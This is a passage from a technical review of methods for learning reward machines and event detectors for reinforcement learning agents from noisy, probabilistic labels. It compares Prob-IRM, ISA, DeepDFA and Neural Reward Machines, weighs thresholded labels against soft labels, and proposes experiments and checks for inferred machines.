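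A blurred row can also mean that the propositions don't determine the outcome. If the coffee machine is out of order on 35% of visits and no detector registers this, the row stays at about (0.35, 0.65) even with a perfect coffee detector, and no rounded machine can be right about every episode. The learner can tell the two cases apart by checking the detector's calibration on labeled examples. It should also compare the rounded and continuous machines on held-out soft traces, since a large drop in likelihood after rounding shows that the machine relied on its blurred rows.

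### Learning the detector from rewards

The recursion can also be used to learn the detector when the reward machine is known. Umili and colleagues set the matrices to those of the known machine and train a neural network that turns each observation into symbol probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted and observed reward at every step. They train the network on the agent's own episodes, alternating between network and policy updates. The policy receives the observation and the current state vector.

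The tests used a grid inspired by Minecraft with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent saw either its coordinates or an image of the grid. In eight tasks, it had to visit items in any order or in sequence, and half of the tasks also had items to avoid. The reward depended on progress through the task. Agents with Neural Reward Machines earned nearly as much reward as agents with the same machine and the true symbols, especially when they saw coordinates. Agents with a recurrent network and no machine generally did much worse.

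The results were weaker when only success and failure counted. In the 2026 *DeepDFA* paper, agents that knew the true symbols reached about 70 to 80 out of 100 on the tasks without items to avoid, then lost some of what they had learned. Agents that had to learn the symbols did worse, scoring only slightly higher than agents with a recurrent network. The paper also warns against reusing old experience while the detector is changing. A stored state vector reflects the detector as it was during the episode, so the learner should recompute the vector from the observations.

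Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained an event detector from success and failure signals alone by using many tasks. They generated 10,000 formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, and converted each to an automaton. Every episode had its own formula, and the agent received 1 for satisfying it, −1 for violating it irrecoverably and 0 otherwise. They trained the detector, which all the automata shared, by minimizing the cross-entropy between predicted and observed rewards.

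Training on many varied tasks helps rule out wrong namings of the symbols, because a naming has to fit every task. For example, a detector that swaps coffee and mail fits the task "fetch both in any order", but in the task "fetch mail, then go to the office" it predicts success when the agent has brought only coffee.

The table compares the average returns of agents that used the learned detector with those of agents that used true labels and those of a 2020 method by Kuo and colleagues, which builds a separate network for each formula from reusable parts. In FlatWorld, the agent moves continuously through a plane with colored zones. The layout in both environments changed every episode.

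| Environment and tasks | Learned detector | Kuo and colleagues | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences in parallel | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| Grid, longer sequences than in training | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Grid, with an item to avoid | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| FlatWorld, several sequences in parallel | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| FlatWorld, more sequences than in training | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
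| FlatWorld, with a zone to avoid | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |

On the grid, the detector converged within a million frames, or 5% of a training run. In FlatWorld, its accuracy exceeded 95% even on the tasks with a zone to avoid, where no agent learned to act, not even the one given the true labels. An agent can therefore earn a low return even when its detector is good, just as it can when its machine is correct.

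Pannacci and colleagues use probabilities only to train the detector. During an episode, the agent takes the most probable symbol and updates its formula as if that symbol were certain, as in naive tracking.

The method of Pannacci and colleagues needs thousands of known tasks, so it can't infer an unknown machine, but it could provide the detector for a learner that can. An agent could learn to recognize coffee, mail and the office from known tasks, keep the detector fixed, and infer the machine for a new task from soft labels. The detector's probabilities would first need a calibration check, because they measured only its accuracy.

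Other recent work uses the frozen automaton to train networks that generate sequences. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) turns known rules into a DeepDFA layer for networks that predict how a business process will continue. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) does the same for policies that generate their output step by step. The policy samples sequences with the Gumbel-Softmax, which yields nearly discrete symbols but still allows gradients to pass. The automaton then computes the probability that a sampled sequence obeys the rule, and minimizing the loss raises this probability.

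The recursion already sums over every label sequence, so learning a reward machine requires this kind of sampling only if detector errors repeat. In that case, a learner could draw one near-definite label per square and still train the machine by gradient descent.

### Learning the detector and the machine together

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili make the detector network, the transition matrices and the output matrix all trainable. The loss is again the cross-entropy between predicted and observed rewards. They also apply the softmax with a temperature of 0.5 to the detector's output, which pushes that output toward a single symbol at each step. The learner can count the different rewards it observes, but someone has to choose the numbers of symbols and states.

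Dewidar and Umili used the Minecraft-like tasks, with five runs per task, and compared their agents with ones that had a two-layer recurrent network (an LSTM). The reward curves were almost the same with 5 states as with 30, which they take as a sign that the number of states doesn't matter much.

But five states are too few for some of these tasks. Visiting three items in any order requires recording which items the agent has visited, and the smallest deterministic machine for this has eight states. Visiting two items in sequence and a third at any time requires six states. If agents with five-state machines earned about as much as agents with 30-state machines, they did so on these tasks without the true machine.

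When the detector and the machine are both learned, no amount of data can determine which symbol stands for which event. If the detector calls coffee "symbol 1" and mail "symbol 2", swapping the two names in the detector and the two matrices in the machine leaves every prediction unchanged. Five symbols can be renamed in 120 ways, and all of them fit any task equally well. If the machine is already known, most renamings conflict with it, and rewards can rule them out.

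This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent keeps its detector and machine together, but it matters when a person wants to read the machine or combine it with another detector. On a small grid, a person can name symbol 1 by looking at which squares produce it. With camera input, a few labeled images would show what the symbol means.

Merged symbols, such as one symbol for both coffee and tea, do more harm because naming the symbols afterwards can't separate the two events. Shehab and colleagues' SAT-based method faces the same ambiguity. They fix one square's label in advance to remove some equivalent solutions, and aim only for a machine that explains the agent's behavior as well as the true one.

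Fixed, calibrated detectors avoid the problem. If the calibration is doubtful, a compromise is to train only a temperature and an offset for each detector alongside the machine. These can correct overconfidence or a wrong prior but can't turn a coffee detector into a mail detector. None of these papers does this.

### Gradient descent or symbolic search

SAT solvers and ILASP guarantee the smallest or best-scoring machine if they finish in time, but gradient descent does not. If DeepDFA fits the traces badly, the cause could be noise, too few states or a poor initialization, and only further runs can tell these apart. However, DeepDFA tolerates contradictory traces and uses probabilities directly, and its running time depends much less on how hard the combinatorial problem is.

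DeepDFA's advantage on large automata matters less for reward machines than for automata in general. Most tasks in this literature need fewer than ten states, and at that size DFA-Inductor was about as fast on clean data with two symbols. Symbolic search has more trouble with noise, as in Prob-IRM's long searches for the VisitABCD machine. A differentiable learner might do better on noisy data, but none of the experiments with DeepDFA or Neural Reward Machines includes Prob-IRM as a baseline.

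Symbolic search also makes it easier to use what the designer knows. Shehab and colleagues can add one line to their SAT problem to require that if an event moves the machine to a new state and immediately repeats, the machine stays there. In a differentiable automaton, the designer can fix individual matrix entries, for example so that the machine never leaves uA or uR. But a condition that links several transitions has to be added as a penalty in the loss, and the trained automaton may still violate it.

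The rules that ILASP learns are also easier to read. A table over all 256 labels has 512 transitions for the Coffee machine's two non-final states, instead of five edges. Someone checking the machine would first have to do a small search for logical formulas equivalent to the table.

Gradient training and symbolic search could be combined. The learner would train several automata, round each one to a discrete machine, and score the machines on the original soft labels with the exact belief update. A symbolic search could then start from the best machine, simplify its conditions, and try changing two transitions at once. Gradient descent can't find such a pair of changes when each is useless without the other.

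## Do probabilities recover the task better than thresholded labels?

Learners that keep the probabilities need belief updates, sampled traces or differentiable automata. Thresholding the probabilities is much simpler because it turns them into ordinary traces that a standard learner can use. Keeping them is worth the extra work only if the learned machine is closer to the true one, and there is still little evidence that it is.

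### What a threshold discards

The argument for soft labels is that thresholds discard information. In the example with three traces, a threshold of 0.5 erased the difference between coffee probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, and a learner that prefers small machines then chose the wrong machine.

How much thresholding loses depends on the scores. Suppose the coffee detector is calibrated, the office detector is perfect, and each episode reaches the office after one coffee detection. Half of the detections score 0.95 and half score 0.55. Thresholding at 0.5 labels them all {coffee}, and a learner that knows how often such detections are right would give each a probability of 0.75. Over 20 episodes, using the separate scores typically makes the true machine's likelihood 11 times higher than using 0.75 for every detection. The likelihood of a rival machine that ignores coffee stays the same. If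 the scores are 0.99 and 0.9 instead, the factor is only 1.6. Thresholding loses little when a detector's scores lie close to 0 or 1.

Soft labels can even do worse than a good cut if the detector is overconfident. Suppose seven episodes reach the office without a coffee detection. In two of them, the agent had coffee, the detector missed it, and the episode succeeded. The other five episodes continued. The detector reported 0.0001 for coffee in all seven, although the correct value was 2/7, or 0.29. The office detector reported 0.9. Here is how the true machine, "coffee, then office", compares with the machine "office":

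| Labels and score | Better machine | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, traces left unexplained | "coffee, then office" | 2 against 5 |
| Overconfident soft labels, likelihood | "office" | 1,000 to 1 |
| Calibrated soft labels, likelihood | "coffee, then office" | 1,800 to 1 |
| Overconfident soft labels, expected consistency | "coffee, then office" | 5.0 against 2.3 |

The damage comes from combining overconfident probabilities with a logarithmic score. Prob-IRM's search is less exposed to this failure than a learner that maximizes the likelihood, because it adds up sampled traces.

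### Prob-IRM against other agents

Parac and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They trained four kinds of agent with PPO:

- **Prob-IRM** learns its machine from sampled traces and gives the policy the belief over the machine's states.
- **ISA** learns from the raw detections as if they were correct and gives the policy a single machine state.
- **The handcrafted machine** is the correct one, and the policy receives the belief over its states.
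- **The recurrent policy** has no machine. It receives the detectors' probabilities and has to remember what matters.

In these experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in CoffeeMail, where both the coffee and mail sensors were. The sensor confidence was 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. Each OfficeWorld experiment covered five sets of ten random maps, and each WaterWorld experiment covered five random seeds for the positions and speeds of the balls. The measure was the average return during training, excluding the shaping reward.

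| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Matches the handcrafted machine, but learns more slowly | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never reaches the goal consistently |
| CoffeeMail | Comparable to the handcrafted machine | Good without noise, even worse than on Coffee with it | Fails |
| VisitABCD | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Good without noise, doesn't converge with it | Fails |
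| RGB | Close to the handcrafted machine | Good without noise, much worse with it | Learns much more slowly |
| RG-B | Matches the handcrafted machine in return and speed | Worse with noise | Learns more slowly, but solves the task |
| RGBC | Solves the task at every noise level | Fails even without noise | Makes no progress |

Parac and colleagues trace the weaker VisitABCD result at 0.8 to one particularly difficult seed out of five.

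ISA failed on RGBC even with perfect sensors, so noise can't explain that failure. ISA had done better in Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' experiments, and Parac and colleagues attribute the difference to their own training setup. The original ISA searches after every counterexample, but in their setup the agent finishes a batch of 32,768 steps before any search. WaterWorld episodes last at most 150 steps, so each batch contained at least 218 episodes. ISA had to explain all the conflicting ones at once, and its search ran out of time. The same setup may also have contributed to ISA's poor results with noisy sensors, where conflicts are more common.

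Even without this problem, the comparison with ISA wouldn't isolate the effect of soft labels, because the two learners differ in other ways. Prob-IRM can leave some traces unexplained, balances the three outcomes and tracks a belief, while ISA has to explain every trace and treats each detection as certain. The results do show that a learner designed for noise handles it better than one that isn't. The recurrent policy received the same kind of soft labels as Prob-IRM and usually did much worse, so the probabilities were not enough without a machine.

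The earlier experiments by Parać and colleagues used only the handcrafted machine as a baseline, but they included much noisier sensors, with a confidence of 0.5. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which required rounding the beliefs to a fixed number of decimals. Prob-IRM often matched the handcrafted machine in a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were CoffeeMail at 0.5, where many agents replaced their machine near the end of training, and VisitABCD at 0.8 and 0.5.

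When all the sensors in the Coffee task were noisy, runs at 0.5 didn't finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.75. The time is spent searching for a machine, so a handcrafted one doesn't have this limit. Thresholding gives the search one trace per episode instead of many different samples, so the search could be faster on noisy data, but neither paper compares running times.

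### The threshold test

Both papers include one direct test of thresholding, in which agents learned the Coffee task with noisy coffee, office and decoration sensors at a confidence of 0.8. The agents counted a proposition as true if its probability exceeded a threshold of either 0.7 or 0.9, and followed the machine as if the resulting labels were certain. They did well with the 0.7 threshold. The 0.9 threshold rejected every detection, so they had no events from which to learn a machine.

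This all-or-nothing result occurs because the sensors are binary. A coffee sensor at this setting reports only two probabilities, 0.8 when it fires and about 0.0001 when it doesn't. Every threshold between these values produces the same labels as the sensor's raw readings, and every threshold above 0.8 produces no events. The test therefore provides little evidence about graded detectors, where raising the threshold gradually replaces false detections with missed ones and the best threshold is an intermediate one.

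Parac and colleagues conclude that thresholding is brittle because it needs either careful tuning or precise knowledge of the posterior. But Prob-IRM needs that knowledge too, since it computes its soft labels from the sensor's error rates and the prior. A designer who has these numbers can calculate the posterior and set the threshold below it. A threshold of 0.5 would have worked at both noise levels in the 2026 experiments. It would fail for the 0.99 office sensor, whose detections have a posterior of 0.48, but using the raw readings avoids that problem.

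The papers can't be quite right that the 0.7 cut identifies the propositions correctly, because it keeps every detection at this confidence, and a fifth of those are false for an agent that visits all squares equally. But false alarms are rare per step. In a 15-step episode, the coffee and office sensors together give at least one about 10% of the time. The hard labels in this test were therefore already nearly perfect for an agent that had learned the task.

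The 0.7 cut produces the same kind of labels as the raw readings that ISA used. Agents with the 0.7 cut did well on Coffee with three noisy sensors, while ISA did much worse at 0.8 even though only its coffee sensor was noisy. The labels can't explain this gap, so it probably comes from the learner. Being allowed to leave traces unexplained seems to have mattered more on this task than keeping the probabilities, although this is an inference from separate experiments on one short task.

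### Trained classifiers

The experiment that replaced the sensors with linear classifiers was a better opportunity to test thresholding, because linear classifiers can give graded scores. Parac and colleagues' classifiers had average F1 scores from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for the mail. F1 varied between the ten runs, and the worst decoration classifier reached only 0.40.

This test compared only Prob-IRM and the handcrafted machine. Both reached mediocre returns, and Prob-IRM was slightly worse. The test didn't include thresholded labels, ISA or recalibrated scores, so it can't show whether the probabilities helped.

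Two features of the setup may explain the mediocre returns. First, training episodes end when the beliefs in uA and uR add up to at least 0.5, so a single false decoration detection with a score above 0.5 is enough to end one. Second, the agent in OfficeWorld observes only its position, so a classifier trained on those observations gives a square the same score on every visit. Independent updating then counts the same error again each time the agent returns. A hard label would repeat the error too, but it would have its full effect on the first visit.

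### Longer tasks

In the task-length experiment, where sensor confidence was 0.8, returns fell once a task had more than three locations. Parac and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of error-free goal traces.

Much of that shortage comes from sampling. At this confidence, a sensor for a single square misses only one visit in 429. The raw readings of a successful episode therefore nearly always include every required event. Sampling then deletes each of these events with a probability of 0.2. The next table assumes eight steps per location and noisy sensors only for the required locations. It gives the chance that a trace from a successful episode contains exactly the right events:

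| Locations to visit | Raw readings | Sampled trace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 45% |
| 4 | 74% | 32% |
| 5 | 63% | 23% |

Thresholded labels might therefore do better than Prob-IRM on long tasks if the learner is allowed to leave some traces unexplained. Nobody has tested this. ISA's failure on VisitABCD isn't evidence against it, because ISA has to explain every trace, including those with sensor errors.

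Better calibration would reduce the gap. The probability of 0.8 is for an agent that visits all squares equally. If a trained agent visits each of five locations once in 40 steps, the prior for each event is higher, and the same detection has a probability of 0.92. This would raise the share of samples that keep all five events from 33% to 65%. A learner that revised the labels after each success, as in expectation-maximization, could increase that share further.

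### When the learned machine beats the correct one

On Coffee with all three sensors noisy, the agent received more reward with the machine Prob-IRM learned than with the correct, handcrafted machine, which Parac and colleagues had intended as an upper bound on performance.

They attribute the difference to false alarms. At a confidence of 0.8, a false coffee detection moves 80% of the belief from u0 to u1. If a false office detection follows, it moves 80% of that belief to uA. The belief in uA is then 0.64, above the limit of 0.5, so the episode ends even though the agent has done nothing useful. With the correct machine, such a pair of false alarms would occur in about 1% of 50-step episodes and nearly half of 500-step episodes. Untrained agents are affected most because their episodes are longest. The learned machine moved belief towards uA more slowly, so fewer episodes ended falsely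 and the policy was easier to train.

The higher return doesn't show whether the learned machine was correct. Two machines that agree on every true event sequence can still move belief between states at different speeds when the labels are noisy. A machine can also be slower because it demands an event that the task doesn't require. For example, if it required a second coffee visit, it would take three false alarms to end the episode, but the machine would misjudge an agent that fetched coffee only once. Both kinds of machine can get a higher return because false alarms move them more slowly toward the end of the episode.

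The advantage would probably shrink if the system tracked the correct machine's state better. It also depends on the rule that ends an episode at 0.5. With a limit of 0.7, the pair of false alarms would not end the episode, but neither would a genuine coffee run with one detection of each event.

### Studies that know the true machine

The experiments with Prob-IRM measure returns and running times, but not agreement with the correct machine. The 2024 abstract describes the learned machines as "potentially imperfect". Parac and colleagues have published the learned machines from every run of the 2026 experiments, so anyone could test each one for equivalence to the handcrafted machine without training any agents.

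Verginis and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds an equivalent machine, but their experiments measure how many steps the agents needed to succeed. Li and colleagues compare hard and soft labels with the machine known in advance, and find that the better choice depends on the environment. Parac and Ardon test equivalence, but a language model generated the machines in their test from a task description.

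The *DeepDFA* experiments come closest to testing structure recovery, since they compare learned automata with a known target by accuracy and size. However, the one experiment with noisy symbols used one program to learn from soft inputs and a different one to learn from hard inputs.

None of these studies varies calibration alone. Lowering the sensor confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the sensor worse, but the probabilities stay calibrated to the same prior. Parac and Ardon came closest by giving agents wrong error rates for an unchanged detector, but those agents already had the correct reward machine.

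### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would keep the detector, the traces and the search fixed, and change only the labels. OfficeWorld would be suitable if, whenever the agent entered a square, the simulation picked a random photograph of what is there and passed it to a real image classifier. The classifier's scores would be graded and contain realistic errors, while the true labels and the true machine would be known. The simulation would use the same photograph for a square throughout an episode so that errors repeat, since picking a new one at every step would make them independent.

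Prob-IRM's agents collect their own traces, so a difference in the machine changes the data for the next search. A fair test needs traces from a policy that doesn't depend on the inferred machine, such as a mixture of random episodes and episodes from an agent with the correct machine. Every version of the learner would receive the same episodes with one of these kinds of label:

| Labels | What the learner knows |
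|---|---|
| True labels | Every event without error |
| Hard labels from a tuned threshold | Which detections passed the cut |
| The same hard labels with measured error rates | Also how often labels of each kind are right |
| Raw scores | The classifier's own estimate for each detection |
| Recalibrated scores | A corrected estimate for each detection |

Running the learner on the true labels tests whether the traces are sufficient to identify the machine. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026), a paper on inferring automata from fixed data, uses the term characteristic sample for a set of accepted and rejected sequences that lets a given algorithm identify its target. If the learner can't find the Coffee machine from the true labels, the episodes lack some of the necessary sequences, and a failure with soft labels would not be evidence about the detector.

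Comparing raw with recalibrated scores isolates the effect of calibration. Temperature scaling keeps the detections in the same order, so thresholds can produce the same hard labels from either set of scores, and the experiment needs only one set of hard labels. Comparing recalibrated scores with hard labels that carry error rates shows what the learner gains from having a separate confidence for each detection. If the learner does equally well with both, it benefits from knowing how reliable its detector is on average, and thresholding loses nothing important.

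The experimenter should tune the threshold for each proposition on separate episodes, using the same score as the search. A fixed cut at 0.5 would understate how well thresholding can work, especially for rare events. To test how much miscalibration the learner tolerates, the experimenter could also multiply the recalibrated logits by 0.5, 2 and 4, which makes the detector progressively more confident without changing what it detects.

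The experimenter should compare the verdicts of the inferred and true machines on all short event sequences. Overall agreement can be high even for a bad machine. Suppose the inferred machine accepts on reaching the office and rejects on touching a decoration, but ignores coffee. With four possible labels (nothing, coffee, office or decoration), there are 64 sequences of length three, and this machine agrees with the true one on 44 of them, or 69%. It gets all 8 successful sequences right, but only 8 of the 20 that should leave the task unfinished. The experimenter should report agreement separately for each outcome, along with how often the two machines agree on every sequence.

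Complete agreement between the candidate and the true machine is easy to check in a small grid. The experimenter starts both machines in u0 with the agent on its starting square, then follows every possible move, recording the square and the two machine states. With 108 squares, four states in the true machine and ten in the candidate, there are at most 4,320 combinations. If the machines give the same verdict in every reachable combination, they agree on every sequence that this map allows. Otherwise, the search returns an episode on which their verdicts differ. Repeating the check on new maps shows whether the candidate also matches the true machine there.

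Five runs per condition would be too few. To reliably detect a rise in the recovery rate from 60% to 80%, the experimenter would need about 80 independent sets of traces per condition, or fewer with a paired analysis, since all conditions share the same sets. That many runs is feasible because the experiment doesn't train a policy for each inferred machine. On Coffee, the search took less than 0.01% of Prob-IRM's training time.

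### Checking an inferred machine

Outside a simulation, the true machine is unknown and nobody can measure recovery directly. Several checks can still expose a wrong machine.

The learner should set aside some episodes before the search and compute the finished machine's likelihood on their original soft labels, with one term per episode and a small allowance for unexpected outcomes. This score means little on its own, so the learner should compare it with the scores of three alternatives: the same machine with one edge removed, the best machine with one fewer state, and a machine with one more state. Suppose the chosen machine scores 0.05 higher per episode than an alternative on 200 held-out episodes, and the difference varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.035, so this is weak evidence that the chosen machine is better. If the machine will be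 used in different buildings, the held-out episodes should come from different layouts.

The machine's final belief in uA is its predicted probability of success. If episodes with a prediction of about 0.8 succeed only 60% of the time, the detectors are overconfident, their errors repeat, or the machine lacks a condition. Grouping the episodes by route helps distinguish these causes. A missing condition tends to produce errors on particular routes, while an overconfident detector produces them wherever it fires.

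A person can watch recordings of some episodes and write down the true events. If the propositions are sufficient for the task, a correct machine gives the right output on every one of these sequences, so a single wrong output is enough to reject the inferred machine. If the machine is right on all of 50 random episodes, its error rate on episodes of that kind is probably below 6%. Rare routes need to be checked separately because a random sample may contain none.

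**Distinguishing sequences.** When two candidates have similar scores, the designer can find the shortest sequence for which they give different outcomes and have the agent carry it out. For "coffee, then office" and "office", the agent walks straight to the office without coffee. If the episode continues and the office detector reports 0.9, the result favors "coffee, then office" by about 10 to 1. To distinguish "coffee, then office" from "mail, then office", the agent should fetch the mail, skip the coffee and go to the office. A few such episodes can be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones, because a trained agent rarely takes these routes on its own. If the building makes the sequence impossible, the designer needs to test in a different building.

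Forward-backward smoothing gives the expected number of times the machine used each edge in the stored episodes. An edge with an expected count of 0.3 has almost no evidence behind it, even if the machine as a whole has a high likelihood. The direct edge from u0 to uA in the Coffee machine would often have a count this low, and so would an edge that fits one sensor error. The designer can test such an edge with a distinguishing sequence or use knowledge of the task to decide whether it belongs.

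Running the search again on random subsets of the episodes, with new samples if the method uses them, shows which parts of the reward machine are stable. If the condition "coffee" appears in 19 of 20 inferred machines and the condition "not A" in 3, the second is probably noise. A stable result can still be wrong. If every route to the office passes the coffee machine, for example, all 20 may leave out "coffee" even though the task requires it.
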